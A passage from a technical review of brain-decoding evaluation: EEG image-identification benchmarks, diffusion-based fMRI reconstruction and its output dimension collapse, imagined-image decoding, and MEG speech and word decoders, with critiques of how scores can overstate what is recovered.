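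Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. When Yadav and colleagues ran SAMGA's official code under their own settings, it scored 29.6% on new people instead of 34.4%. *Autoregressive Visual Decoding from EEG Signals* (Dai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists NICE at 24.2% within one person, while Jiang and colleagues list 16.1%. The benchmark also has no separate validation set. *GALA* (Forest, Lioi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many teams therefore save several versions of a network during training and keep the one that does best on the test person's data. It estimates that this inflates one decoder's score on new people by 3.6 points. The test concepts then influence the final decoder even though they are absent from its training set.

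The rise from 5.8% to 91.3% is still far too large to dismiss this way. Much of the recent gain came from changes to the image vectors. UBP blurs fine image detail that EEG is unlikely to carry. Shallow Alignment takes its vectors from the middle of the vision model, which retains more visual structure than the final, more abstract layers. SAMGA learns how to mix five middle layers. Jiang and colleagues found that this mixture scored 91.3%, compared with 87.8% for a single layer.

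The vision models have probably seen most of the 200 concepts in their own training. If so, the test would not count as zero-shot by the standard of Xian and colleagues. This matters less for brain decoding, where the question is what information the EEG carries, and the EEG network was not trained on recordings for those concepts. But it does limit how new the concepts are, because the decoder can use the vision models' detailed representation of how pictures of teapots relate to pictures of cups, and the recording only has to indicate a position within it.

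The single photograph per concept is a bigger limitation. When the decoder picks the photograph of an antelope, it may have detected something about antelopes, or only a brown shape on a pale background. Either would be enough to pick the right photograph if no other picture on the list fits. Gao and colleagues' decoder also had a component that matched recordings to a language model's representations of the concepts' names. This component chose the right name 10.4% of the time, whereas the full decoder chose the right photograph 55.0% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the name component did not have to perform well alone. Even so, identifying the photograph was much easier than identifying the concept by name.

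### Twelve pictures of each concept

In a May 2026 study, Gao and colleagues tested the effect of having only one candidate photograph per concept. They kept the 200 test recordings but added 11 more photographs of each test concept to the candidate list, for a total of 2,400. For the full decoder and two of its intermediate representations, they counted how often the first choice showed the right concept and how often it was the exact photograph the person had seen.

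| Representation | Right photograph of 200 | Right concept among 2,400 photographs | Exact photograph of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple visual features | 27.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Higher-level visual features | 47.1% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Full decoder | 55.0% | 17.1% | 5.9% |
| Chance | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

The chance of picking the right concept at random stayed at 0.5%, because each concept still accounted for one in every 200 photographs. The full decoder's accuracy fell by more than two thirds, even though each trial now had 12 acceptable answers instead of one.

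The decoder's score on the standard test, with one image per concept, seems to rest largely on properties of the particular photograph, which were enough to distinguish it from 199 very different pictures. Gao and colleagues instead describe this test as mainly a measure of coarse discrimination between classes. But if the decoder had mainly read the concept, the other 11 photographs of an antelope should also have ranked near the top, and its accuracy on concepts should have fallen much less. In their results, a photograph of some other concept usually ranked first.

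The drop is larger than the longer list alone would cause. Under the normal model described earlier, a decoder that scores 55% with 200 candidates would still pick the exact photograph about 28% of the time from 2,400 unrelated ones. The full decoder scored 5.9%. Competition from the 11 other pictures of the same concept could explain much of that gap, but not why the concept score was also below 28%. That score may have been low because some of the new photographs were hubs, meaning that their vectors lie close to many others and they are therefore chosen too often.

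The full decoder retained some information about the exact photograph. When it got the concept right, it chose the exact photograph about a third of the time (5.9 out of 17.1), whereas guessing among the 12 photographs would be right one time in 12.

The three representations also differ more than the standard test showed. With 200 photographs to choose from, simple visual features scored half as well as the full decoder. On the longer list, they identified the concept at only twice the chance rate, and the full decoder was 17 times as accurate.

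Jiang and colleagues tested SAMGA only on galleries of 200 images, so we can't tell from these results how far its 91.3% accuracy would fall on a larger gallery. A decoder that is nearly perfect on 200 images may well lose less accuracy than one that scores 55%. Testing SAMGA on a larger gallery would take little extra work.

### Forcing a one-to-one match

In the standard test, each of the 200 images is the answer to exactly one of the 200 recordings. A decoder that receives all the recordings at once can also exploit this to correct its choices.

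Suppose there are three recordings, made while someone looked at a dog, a car and a cup, in that order. The decoder gives each recording and image a similarity score:

| | Dog image | Car image | Cup image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 (dog) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Recording 2 (car) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Recording 3 (cup) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the decoder handles each recording separately, it chooses the dog every time and gets one out of three right. If each recording must instead be matched to a different image, there are six possible assignments, and the decoder chooses the one with the highest total score. Dog, car, cup has the highest total, 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.9. The runner-up, car, dog, cup, totals 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.4. The best assignment is correct for all three recordings, although the scores in the table have not changed.

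The program can identify the cup by elimination alone, even if the third recording contains no information. If we replace that recording's scores with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the order dog, car, cup still has the highest total, at 1.7.

With 200 images, there are too many possible assignments to check one by one, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently. Forest and colleagues applied it to the scores of a decoder tested on new people, and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 63.3%. The algorithm used no labels and the decoder's scores did not change. The 31-point gain came from the design of the test, in which no image is the correct answer more than once.

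This matters for a growing group of methods that adjust a decoder to a new person using all of that person's unlabeled test recordings together. Forest and colleagues ran several of these methods on the standard test. SATTC reached 48.0% and SCORE reached 52.4%, both below the 63.3% that the assignment control achieved with their own decoder. SCORE beat the control only when they paired it with that decoder, reaching 66.8%. Yadav and colleagues raised their score from 35.3% to 48.1% by aligning all the test recordings with the images at once. They report the two scores separately, but without a one-to-one control it is hard to tell how much of the gain depends on having equal numbers of recordings and images.

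Forest and colleagues built their own calibration method, GALA, which reached 79.1% on the same test. It treats a new person's recordings as a distorted copy of the cloud of image vectors and searches for the shift, rescaling and rotation that would align the two. GALA scored 16 points above the control, which suggests that it does more than exploit the one-to-one design.

Their other tests support this better. They split the 80 viewings of each image into groups of 20, averaged each group into one recording, and gave GALA the recordings one at a time. It had to decode each recording before using it for calibration. In one version, a quarter of the images never appeared and the others appeared with unequal frequency. After 20 minutes, the decoder without calibration scored 28.0%, a forced assignment that used every image equally often scored 34.9%, and GALA scored 56.1%. GALA had learned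 something about the person that helped with the next recording. But it had access to the gallery throughout, and many of the images came up repeatedly, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it would decode pictures outside that gallery.

### When the list is real

Forest and colleagues also make a good case for identification itself. They describe a person who cannot speak and who uses a brain-computer interface to ask for food, drinks or other objects on a screen. The device displays the options, so the candidates are known in advance. It has to tell a glass of water from the other options, not reconstruct it, so accuracy on those options is the right measure. For this use, it is good design to choose options that are easy to tell apart.

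The argument justifies using a known list, but not assuming that each item is the answer exactly once. A user may ask for water five times in a day and never ask for the radio. Forest and colleagues accept this, which is why they tested GALA with unequal frequencies and unused images. They also recommend reporting the Hungarian control alongside any results on the standard 200-image test.

Their experiments are still some way from such a device. Each recording combined 20 viewings, or four seconds of flashing images, and participants were looking at the picture rather than choosing it from a menu. Forest and colleagues call for tests with live users, changing menus and single viewings. Equipment also matters. On a dataset from 20 people who wore a 32-channel headset, their decoder scored about 9% on new people even with 40 viewings per recording, and GALA raised this only to about 12%.

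The fixed menu therefore defends a claim about a particular device, not the broader claim that a decoder can read what someone sees.

### Building a stronger test

A stronger test would include old concepts among the candidates, which on THINGS-EEG2 means ranking 1,854 concepts instead of 200. It should also include recordings for old concepts, so that a decoder cannot do well simply by penalising every familiar answer. Researchers could get these recordings by withholding one of the ten training photographs of each concept. Each person saw a training photograph only four times but a test photograph 80 times, so the decoder could recognise new concepts by their cleaner recordings. Averaging only four of the 80 viewings would match the noise and prevent this. Researchers should report accuracy on old and new concepts separately, since a single average can obscure a sharp drop like SynC's.

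EEG decoders might not lose as much accuracy as the image classifiers did. Many of those classifiers learned a separate scoring rule for each old class, while an EEG decoder compares vectors in one shared space. But training moves the vectors of recordings towards those of old photographs, so some bias towards old photographs is plausible.

The distractors should include near neighbours of the target. If the person saw an antelope, the list should contain deer, goats and other brown animals in grassland. Jiang and colleagues found that their decoder produced similar vectors for different animals, and similar vectors for different foods, so a list of only animals would probably be harder than a mixed list of the same size. The experimenter could choose the neighbours with a vision model other than the decoder's, so that the choice does not depend on the same errors.

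With several photographs per concept, researchers can test whether a decoder identifies the concept or the particular photograph. The gallery of 2,400 only partly separates the two because it still contains the photograph the person saw. If researchers removed that photograph and kept the other 11 of the same concept, the decoder could succeed only by using what different pictures of an antelope have in common. They could also run the reverse test, with only the true photograph and those 11 as candidates. Knowing the concept would not help, and chance would be one in 12. Future datasets could go further by recording responses to several photographs of each test concept.

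Finally, some trials should have no correct answer in the gallery. A researcher can create these from existing data by deleting the true photograph and running the same recording again. (GALA's unused images don't test this, because every recording still had its answer in the gallery.) The decoder then needs a rule for when to give no answer, such as a minimum similarity. A high threshold avoids false answers but also rejects correct ones, so the researcher should report both rates across a range of thresholds. If the gallery includes other photographs of the same concept, the researcher must also specify whether choosing one counts as correct.

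Declining is difficult to learn, as the computer vision results show. Xian and colleagues tested a version of the CMT method that first checks whether a photograph belongs to any old class. On the animals, this step raised accuracy on new classes from 0.9% to 8.4%, with almost no loss on the old ones. On the birds, it lowered accuracy on new classes from 7.2% to 4.7%, perhaps because new bird species look so much like the old ones.

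## When a decoder draws a realistic picture, has it reconstructed what was seen?

Recent picture decoders typically work in two steps. A translator, often a linear regression, converts brain activity into latent features, the numbers an AI model uses to represent an image or text. A generator then turns these features into a picture. The generator is often a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the features, until a picture is left. Diffusion models learn from vast collections of images and can draw a sharp, plausible scene from very little guidance.

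The generator in this pipeline can add details that the translator didn't recover from the scan, so its pictures may not be reconstructions in the strict sense, even though there is no candidate list. If the translator recovers only "giraffe", the generator will still draw a complete giraffe in a complete landscape, and nobody can tell from the picture alone which parts came from the scan.

Shirakawa and colleagues investigated this question by examining the components of two well-known decoders. The first, by Takagi and Nishimoto (2023), translates brain activity into two sets of features. One set, from an autoencoder (a network that compresses and restores pictures), gives a blurry initial image. The other, from CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), represents the meaning of a caption. The generator, Stable Diffusion, then redraws the blurry image to fit the decoded meaning.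 The second decoder, Brain-Diffuser by Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023), works similarly but also decodes CLIP's features for the picture itself.

### Good pictures on one dataset, poor ones on another

Both teams had tested their decoders on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a collection of fMRI recordings from eight people who looked at thousands of everyday photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues largely confirmed the published results on one person's data from this set. Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and subject matter of the test photographs. Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder did slightly worse than in the original paper but still got the subject matter right.

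The team then trained and tested both decoders on Deeprecon, a dataset their own laboratory had collected for the 2019 study by Shen and colleagues. Its test set contains photographs from categories that are not in the training set, as well as artificial shapes. Both decoders need captions for training, so the team paid crowd workers to write five for each training photograph. The decoders' pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals far less. Even when the person had seen a plain geometric shape, the decoders produced a realistic picture that looked very different from it.

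iCNN, an older decoder from Shen and colleagues, produced faithful pictures on both datasets. It decodes the features that an image recognition network would compute from the viewed picture, then adjusts an image until its features match the decoded ones. It doesn't use captions.

The comparison between datasets is imperfect because any decoder might do worse on Deeprecon, which has about 8,000 brain samples per person, compared with 30,000 in NSD, and used a scanner with a weaker magnet. The success of iCNN suggests that the Deeprecon scans contain enough information for a recognisable picture, but iCNN was developed on those scans. The team also ran a more informative test within one dataset, changing only the overlap between training and test pictures.

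### Forty kinds of photograph

Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP text features of NSD's photographs on a map that places similar items close together. The photographs formed about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe each one. The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs. Many also closely resembled a training photograph in layout, for example by showing the same kind of animal in the same position.

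Other datasets have similar problems. In the film clips from the 2011 study by Nishimoto and colleagues, the team found many test frames that were nearly identical to training frames, probably because neighbouring frames had been divided between the training and test sets.

To check whether Brain-Diffuser's translator captured anything specific to a test photograph, the team compared the CLIP features it predicted with the true features of that photograph and of all 8,859 training photographs. The test photograph was almost never the closest match. We'd expect about the same result from a decoder that recognises only the cluster. If the clusters were equal in size, about 220 training photographs would share the test photograph's cluster, and a guess among them would be right less than 0.5% of the time.

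The test is hard because the translator had learned to predict the features of those same 8,859 distractors. But features from the middle layers of iCNN's recognition network achieved moderate accuracy on it, so the scans do carry information about individual photographs that the CLIP features did not capture.

The team then removed one cluster at a time from the training data. They retrained the translator, gave it scans of people viewing photographs from the missing cluster, and checked which of the 40 cluster averages its predictions most resembled. As a control, they trained it on the same number of photographs with the cluster left in. Removing the cluster sharply reduced accuracy in every case, often to 0%. After training without the skiing cluster, for instance, the translator assigned photographs of skiers to other clusters.

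Pairwise identification, however, often stayed above 50% for the same predictions. Suppose the translator predicts a surfer when the person saw a skier. That prediction will still be closer to the photograph of the skier than to one of a pizza, so the comparison counts as correct. A team that reported only pairwise scores would have missed that the decoder could not recognise a new kind of picture.

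### Output dimension collapse

The failure on missing clusters follows partly from how linear regression works. Let *X* be a matrix with one row of brain activity per training picture, and *Y* a matrix with the corresponding features. Ridge regression looks for weights *W* that predict *Y* from *X* with a small squared error, and it adds a penalty λ for large weights. The solution is

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

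For a new scan *x*, the predicted features are

*ŷ* = *W*ᵀ*x* = *Y*ᵀ*m* = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ, where *m* = *X*(*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*x*

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the features of the *n* training pictures. The new scan determines the weights *m*, but the prediction is a weighted sum of training features whatever the person is looking at. If the training pictures vary in only a few ways, the predictions can vary only in those ways. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

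For example, suppose there are three features: how much a picture looks like an airplane, how much it looks like a giraffe, and how round its main object is. The training set has 100 airplanes with features (1, 0, 0) and 100 giraffes with features (0, 1, 0). To make decoding easy, suppose the brain has three voxels that each copy one feature without noise. With λ = 100, ridge regression learns to multiply the first two voxels by 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. It gives the third voxel no weight, because roundness never varied in training.

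Now the person looks at a teapot with features (0.2, 0.1, 1). The prediction is (0.1, 0.05, 0). The third voxel registered the roundness perfectly, but any weighted sum of airplane and giraffe features has zero roundness. The prediction is closest to an airplane, so the generator may well draw a convincing airplane.

The collapse is usually partial. If there are more training pictures than features, and the pictures vary at least slightly in every direction, some weighted sum of them can produce any combination of features. But the penalty still pulls predictions towards the main directions of variation in the training set, as Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of work on imagined pictures. If the roundness of the training pictures in the example varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, ridge regression multiplies the third voxel by 2/(2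 + 100), or about 0.02, and predicts (0.1, 0.05, 0.02) for the teapot. This prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with an airplane and 0.38 with the teapot. A smaller penalty would help here, but real scans are noisy and need a substantial one.

Adding more images of airplanes and giraffes would not solve this. In a simulation, Shirakawa and colleagues generated clustered features, computed artificial brain data from them and trained a ridge regression. They kept the number of training samples fixed and varied the number of clusters. With few clusters, the model identified 100% of samples from the clusters it had trained on but 0% from a new cluster. With enough clusters, it did equally well on both.

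In the simulation, the number of training clusters needed to identify new clusters more than half the time grew only about linearly with the number of feature dimensions. It would grow exponentially if the training set had to fill the whole feature space, since ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. The training set has to vary along every dimension, and the model can then combine the dimensions in new ways. The decoder by Miyawaki and colleagues could produce new letters after training on random grids because the grids varied in every square. The simulated data followed a linear rule that suits linear regression, though, so we can't infer from this result how many categories a real dataset would need.

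A small training set can cause the same problem even without clusters. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, measured how much it matters in practice. For each test picture, they found the weighted sum of training features that came closest to the true features. No ridge regression can do better than this best prediction, and calculating it requires no brain data. The squared error of an actual prediction then splits into two parts:

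total error = distance from the actual to the best prediction + distance from the best prediction to the truth

Both distances are squared. On Deeprecon, with 1,200 training pictures and about a million features, the second part, which a better scanner could not reduce, made up 70% of the total error for natural photographs and 40% for artificial shapes.

A decoder can avoid the limit by using a different subset of voxels to predict each feature. The weights *m* then differ between features, so the prediction no longer has to be a weighted sum of whole training pictures. Miyawaki and colleagues and iCNN both select voxels in this way. But when Otsuka and colleagues compared regression with and without voxel selection on Deeprecon, selection reduced the error only modestly, and it didn't help with CLIP features. Their theory predicts a small gain here because the scans are so noisy.

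### How much the generator contributes

Even a perfect translator would not guarantee a faithful picture. To test the generator separately, Shirakawa and colleagues gave each generator the target picture's true features instead of features translated from brain activity. This recovery check shows the best result the pipeline could achieve if the translator made no errors.

iCNN returned pictures that closely resembled the targets. The two diffusion decoders returned pictures with the right subject matter that looked noticeably different. In Brain-Diffuser, the autoencoder features alone gave a good likeness, while the pictures generated from CLIP features departed from the target. CLIP features may specify a giraffe under a tree without fixing where the giraffe stands or how it holds its neck. The generator has to invent such details, and no improvement in brain scanning would correct them.

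This is partly due to which features the designers chose. In a 19-layer recognition network, the team could recover pictures reasonably well from about the 11th layer by adjusting pixels directly, and from the 15th by using a generator trained on natural images. So even fairly abstract visual features can preserve most of a picture.

The generator can also make a decoder look successful when there is no signal. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and, as their paper explained, showed the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values across the test scans, separately for every voxel, which destroyed any link between a scan and its photograph. By choosing the best of five, they still obtained pictures that convincingly resembled the photographs.

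A rough calculation shows how convincing pictures can arise without a signal. If a generator draws at random from 40 equally common kinds of picture, one drawing will be the right kind 2.5% of the time. The best of five independent drawings will be the right kind about 12% of the time, or about 120 times in a test set of 1,000, which is more than enough for a figure. The team published examples rather than a success rate, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also doesn't apply to Brain-Diffuser, whose pictures were not selected this way. In a later report, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures and picked three at random.

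In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) express how strongly an observation supports a claim as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious pictures, which barely depend on the scan. Seeing a realistic picture then multiplies the odds that it is genuine by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If a genuine reconstruction identifies its target among 100 candidates 90% of the time and a spurious picture does so only 1% of the time, a correct identification multiplies the odds by 90. These numbers are illustrative, and the 1% assumes that the distractors are hard enough that a spurious picture identifies the target only at chance.

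### How little of the scan a decoder needs

Another way to measure the brain's contribution is to limit how much information from the scan reaches the decoder. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) inserted a bottleneck that compresses each scan to a short list of numbers before the rest of the pipeline uses it. They trained the bottleneck to preserve whatever helps reconstruction most, then varied the length of the list. They also trained and ran the pipeline on random noise instead of scans to get a no-signal baseline, and supplied the true features, as in the recovery check, to get a ceiling.

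Brain-Diffuser normally receives about 14,000 voxels. The table below shows the shares of its full performance that it reached with only 50 numbers. The last two columns give the approximate range of possible scores for this pipeline.

| Measure of similarity | Share of full score with 50 numbers | No-signal baseline | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (trained on human judgements) | 75% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
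| CLIP features | 95% | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| SSIM (local structure) | 100% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pixel correlation | 89% | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The baselines are high. By the CLIP measure, pictures generated from noise score more than half as much as pictures generated from perfect features. The percentages in the second column therefore look better than they are, because they count from zero instead of from the baseline. If the full CLIP score were 0.70, for example, a decoder that reached 95% of it would score 0.665, but would achieve only 84% of the possible improvement over noise.

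Even the 50 numbers were partly redundant, since about 16 independent dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the original scans. Mayo and colleagues conclude that the decoder uses very little of the recording and that many details in the pictures come from the generator.

I agree with the conclusion about the details, but a short bottleneck can carry a lot of information about which picture someone saw. If each of 16 dimensions took two distinguishable values, they could separate 65,536 pictures. The bottleneck was also trained and tested on NSD. Forty cluster centres fit in a space of at most 40 dimensions, so 50 numbers are enough to represent all of them. The same decoder might need more numbers for a more varied set of pictures.

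The scan supplies Brain-Diffuser with some rough visual properties as well as a category. A bottleneck of very few numbers was enough to carry brightness, contrast and edge strength, and a longer one added little information about them. The class of the largest object needed a longer bottleneck. Mayo and colleagues also applied the method to a decoder that produces text, but its scores were so close to the no-signal baseline that its bottleneck length is hard to interpret.

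### Pictures that people only imagined

Reconstructing an imagined picture is harder still, because the signal in the visual areas is weaker and nobody can observe the target. Researchers usually get around the second problem by asking participants to memorise pictures and recall them on cue. They then compare the decoder's output with the memorised picture, although the participant may have imagined it inaccurately.

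Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima (2024) reported a large advance on this task using recordings from the study by Shen and colleagues. They extended iCNN mainly by adding CLIP features to the decoded target and random noise to the final updates of the picture, which samples from the range of pictures compatible with the scan. For imagined natural images, they reported a pairwise score of 75.6%, compared with 50.4% for their own run of iCNN.

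Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed the study with its public code. They raise several objections:

- The main figures showed reconstructions from one of the three participants. The others, in the supplement, looked noticeably worse. Targets left out of the paper also gave poorer results, and repeated runs on the same scan gave visibly different pictures.
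- The score used the same features that the algorithm had optimised. When the reanalysis team reconstructed pictures from decoded CLIP features alone, the pictures looked very different from their targets. Their pairwise score was still about 75% when measured with CLIP, but close to 50% when measured with pixel correlation.
- The team ran the method with and without CLIP features and with and without the sampling step. No version was consistently best on independent measures of similarity.
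- The sampling step had almost no effect. It changed pixel values by an average of about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The second objection seems the most serious to me. An algorithm that adjusts a picture until it matches the decoded CLIP features will produce a picture that matches the target in CLIP space, provided those features contain even coarse information about the target. We can then learn something about the translator from the score, but very little about the picture. It is harder to judge how selectively the examples were chosen, because the reanalysis relies on visual comparison and the team could not fully control the randomness in the code.

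The critics also have a stake in the outcome, because iCNN came from their laboratory. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that they co-authored the reanalysis, which had not passed peer review when they wrote in 2026. Even so, the circular score and the small effect of sampling are specific results that anyone can test with the published code.

NSD-Imagery, a dataset that Kneeland and colleagues published in 2025, has since made a fairer comparison possible. The eight NSD participants saw and later imagined six simple shapes and six scenes (they also imagined six concepts that a single word might describe). Researchers train decoders on ordinary NSD scans and then apply them to the NSD-Imagery scans. In the human evaluation, 500 raters had to distinguish the reconstruction of the target from one that the same pipeline had produced using different or random brain activity. The generator helps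 both pictures equally, so realism alone gives a score of 50%.

Zhang and colleagues compiled the results from two reports. The table shows how often raters chose correctly.

| Decoder | Seen shapes | Imagined shapes | Seen scenes | Imagined scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| MindEye1 | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |
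| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.0% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 48.3% |

Overall, Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder did not differ significantly from chance on either seen or imagined pictures, which fits the doubts about best-of-five selection. Brain-Diffuser did much better than the case study might suggest. It scored 71.8% on seen shapes, which is evidence that its output depends on the scan even for pictures very unlike its training photographs.

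MindEye2 had the highest score on seen scenes but scored at chance on imagined shapes. MIRAGE uses a ridge regression, so output dimension collapse applies to it directly, yet it had the highest scores on both imagined shapes and imagined scenes. A high score on seen photographs is therefore a poor predictor of how well a decoder will perform on a weaker or unfamiliar signal.

None of these scores shows that the pictures are accurate. Five of the six scenes came from NSD photographs that the participants had seen repeatedly, and a picture from a decoder that recovered only the category could often beat one made from random activity. Raters can also pick the better of two poor likenesses. For imagined shapes and scenes together, the pixel correlation between MIRAGE's pictures and the targets was only 0.10.

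### Do newer decoders escape the criticism?

More teams now test their decoders outside NSD's standard split. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) includes both NSD-Imagery and Deeprecon in its evaluation. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) tests a new decoder, MindHier, on THINGS-fMRI, in which three people saw 720 concepts during training and 100 during testing. On one feature-based measure of distance from the target, where lower is better, MindHier scored 0.589 and an earlier decoder, BrainFlora, scored 0.661. BrainFlora was a weak baseline, however, with a pairwise score of only 57.6% using CLIP features on this dataset.

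*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) addresses the problem of missing clusters more directly. It removes from a person's training data every photograph that contains a given concept, then tests the decoder only on photographs that contain it. To recover the lost accuracy, it gives an encoding model pictures of the missing concept and adds the artificial scans the model predicts to the training data. Across three decoders, four people and twelve concepts, this recovered a large part of the loss without any real scans for the concept.

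The result fits the explanation above. The artificial scans come with real picture features, so they add the missing directions to the weighted sum. The method is also practical, because pictures are much cheaper to collect than scans, and a researcher could add pictures of thousands of concepts. But the researchers chose pictures of the same concept they were going to test. They showed that a decoder can learn a concept without new recordings, but not that it can reconstruct something nobody anticipated. A test on artificial shapes, with no shapes among the added pictures, would help check whether it can.

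### Showing the meaning or reconstructing the picture

Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic pictures are largely a blend of classification into familiar categories and content made up by the generator. That seems right for Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder. It is a little too harsh for Brain-Diffuser, because its autoencoder features carry some information about layout and its pictures of simple shapes do better than the no-signal control. The fine detail in Brain-Diffuser's pictures still can't be trusted.

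The team suggests describing pictures drawn from decoded text features as visualisations of meaning. Suppose a person sees a giraffe on the left, facing a tree, and the decoder draws a giraffe on the right with no tree. The picture correctly shows that the scan indicated "giraffe", and is perhaps more useful for this than a blurry outline. It might help someone who cannot speak. But as a reconstruction of what the person saw, it is wrong in almost every part, and a viewer cannot tell that only the word "giraffe" came from the brain.

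Zhang and colleagues propose a measurement that could separate these two cases. The researcher scores the decoder's pictures as usual, then runs the same pipeline with brain activity from a different trial, keeping the target and the generator's random seeds fixed, and subtracts the second score from the first. If the other trial used a picture from a different category, a decoder that recovers only the category "giraffe" will show a large difference. If it used another photograph of a giraffe, the difference should disappear unless the decoder has recovered something about the particular photograph. Nobody has yet validated this measure on independent data, and a positive result would not show that every visible detail was reconstructed.

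Such checks are still uncommon. Zhang and colleagues looked for ten kinds of information in ten studies of imagined pictures and related decoding tasks. None of the studies reported a recovery check or analysed how its training and test pictures clustered, although researchers could do both without scanning anyone again.

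## Do speech and text decoders recover words or choose among known ones?

Some speech and text decoders match a brain recording to a clip of sound, some choose a word from a list, and some write text without a list. They are easy to confuse because any of them can produce a sentence on a screen. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* and decided not to pool scores across studies, because choosing a candidate, conveying the gist and transcribing the exact words each need a different test.

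### Matching a recording to a clip of sound

In 2023, Défossez and colleagues presented a decoder for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Given three seconds of a listener's MEG, the decoder had to find the matching three seconds of speech among 1,363 clips. Random guessing would pick the right clip 0.07% of the time, but the decoder ranked it first 41.3% of the time, according to Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*.

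The decoder doesn't have to recognise any words. The method resembles the EEG picture decoders described earlier, except that the candidates' vectors come from an existing speech model instead of a vision model.

Suppose a decoder can tell only whether speech is loud or quiet in each of ten 0.3-second slots. That gives 2^10, or 1,024, patterns. If all the patterns are equally common and the decoder reads them without error, it will pick the right clip from about 1,000 candidates 64% of the time, guessing when several clips share a pattern. It would do just as well with a language it had no data on. Real speech is less varied than this and real decoders make mistakes, but very little information about a clip can be enough to identify it.

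Semenkov and colleagues tested which features such a decoder uses. They built a smaller one, using MEG from 27 people, that scored 39.8% among 1,005 clips. To test for silence, for example, they replaced the parts of a recording during which the story was silent with equally long parts from elsewhere in the same person's recording. The replacements came from other silences in one version and from speech in the other. Both versions damage the recording, so the difference between them shows whether the decoder was using silence. The table shows how many more places the right clip fell in the ranking when the replacement lacked the feature.

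| Feature | Extra places lost |
|---|---|
| Silence | 75.6 |
| Loud sound | 60.8 |
| Vowels | 38.7 |
| Sudden changes in the sound | 36.2 |
| Fricatives, such as "f" and "s" | 12.8 |
| Words that are hard to predict from context | 7.3 |
| Word onsets | 1.0 |
| Rare words | −3.0 (no evidence of use) |

Silences last longer than word onsets, so the team replaced more of the recording when testing silences, and the sizes of these effects can't be compared directly. But the decoder clearly uses the pattern of sound and silence. The effect of hard-to-predict words might reflect something more linguistic, although speakers also tend to pronounce such words more slowly and clearly.

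Comprehension can improve a decoder's score even if the decoder matches only sounds, because the brain seems to follow speech more closely when it makes sense. The stories included lists of words in random order, and when the team replaced MEG from these lists with MEG from the normal story, the right clip rose about 18 places in the ranking.

Accuracy also rose with clip length. With 991 candidates throughout, it was 14.4% for clips of 1.5 seconds, 39.9% for three seconds and 62.2% for five. A longer clip provides more brain activity and more distinctive audio. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would pick out a single word, which usually lasts well under a second.

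### Choosing a word from a list

d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants*, moved from clips to words. Their decoder takes the recording around the start of each word and predicts the vector that a language model assigns to that word. It then ranks a list of words by how close their vectors are to the prediction. Every word has a vector, so the list can include words that were absent from training.

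This is a better test of language than matching clips, but a good rank doesn't mean that the decoder recovered the word's meaning. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that their decoder used meaning, but also part of speech, word length and individual letters, especially when people were reading. If someone reads "of", a decoder that detects only that the word is very short may put "of" near the top of the list, along with "to", "in" and "at".

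The largest public dataset for this task is *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026), which contains about 80 hours of MEG from one person, mostly listening to Sherlock Holmes stories, and about 40 minutes from each of 32 others. In its benchmark, a decoder ranks 50 words and succeeds if the right one is in the top ten, so chance is 20%. The benchmark averages accuracy over words, which gives "people" the same weight as "the". Most of the 50 are words like "the", "of", "she" and "was".

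Top-10 accuracy is a lenient measure when there are only 50 candidate words. Suppose the words fell into five groups of ten, such as pronouns and verbs. A decoder that could identify only the word's group would score 100% on top-10 accuracy and, by guessing within the group, about 10% on top-1.

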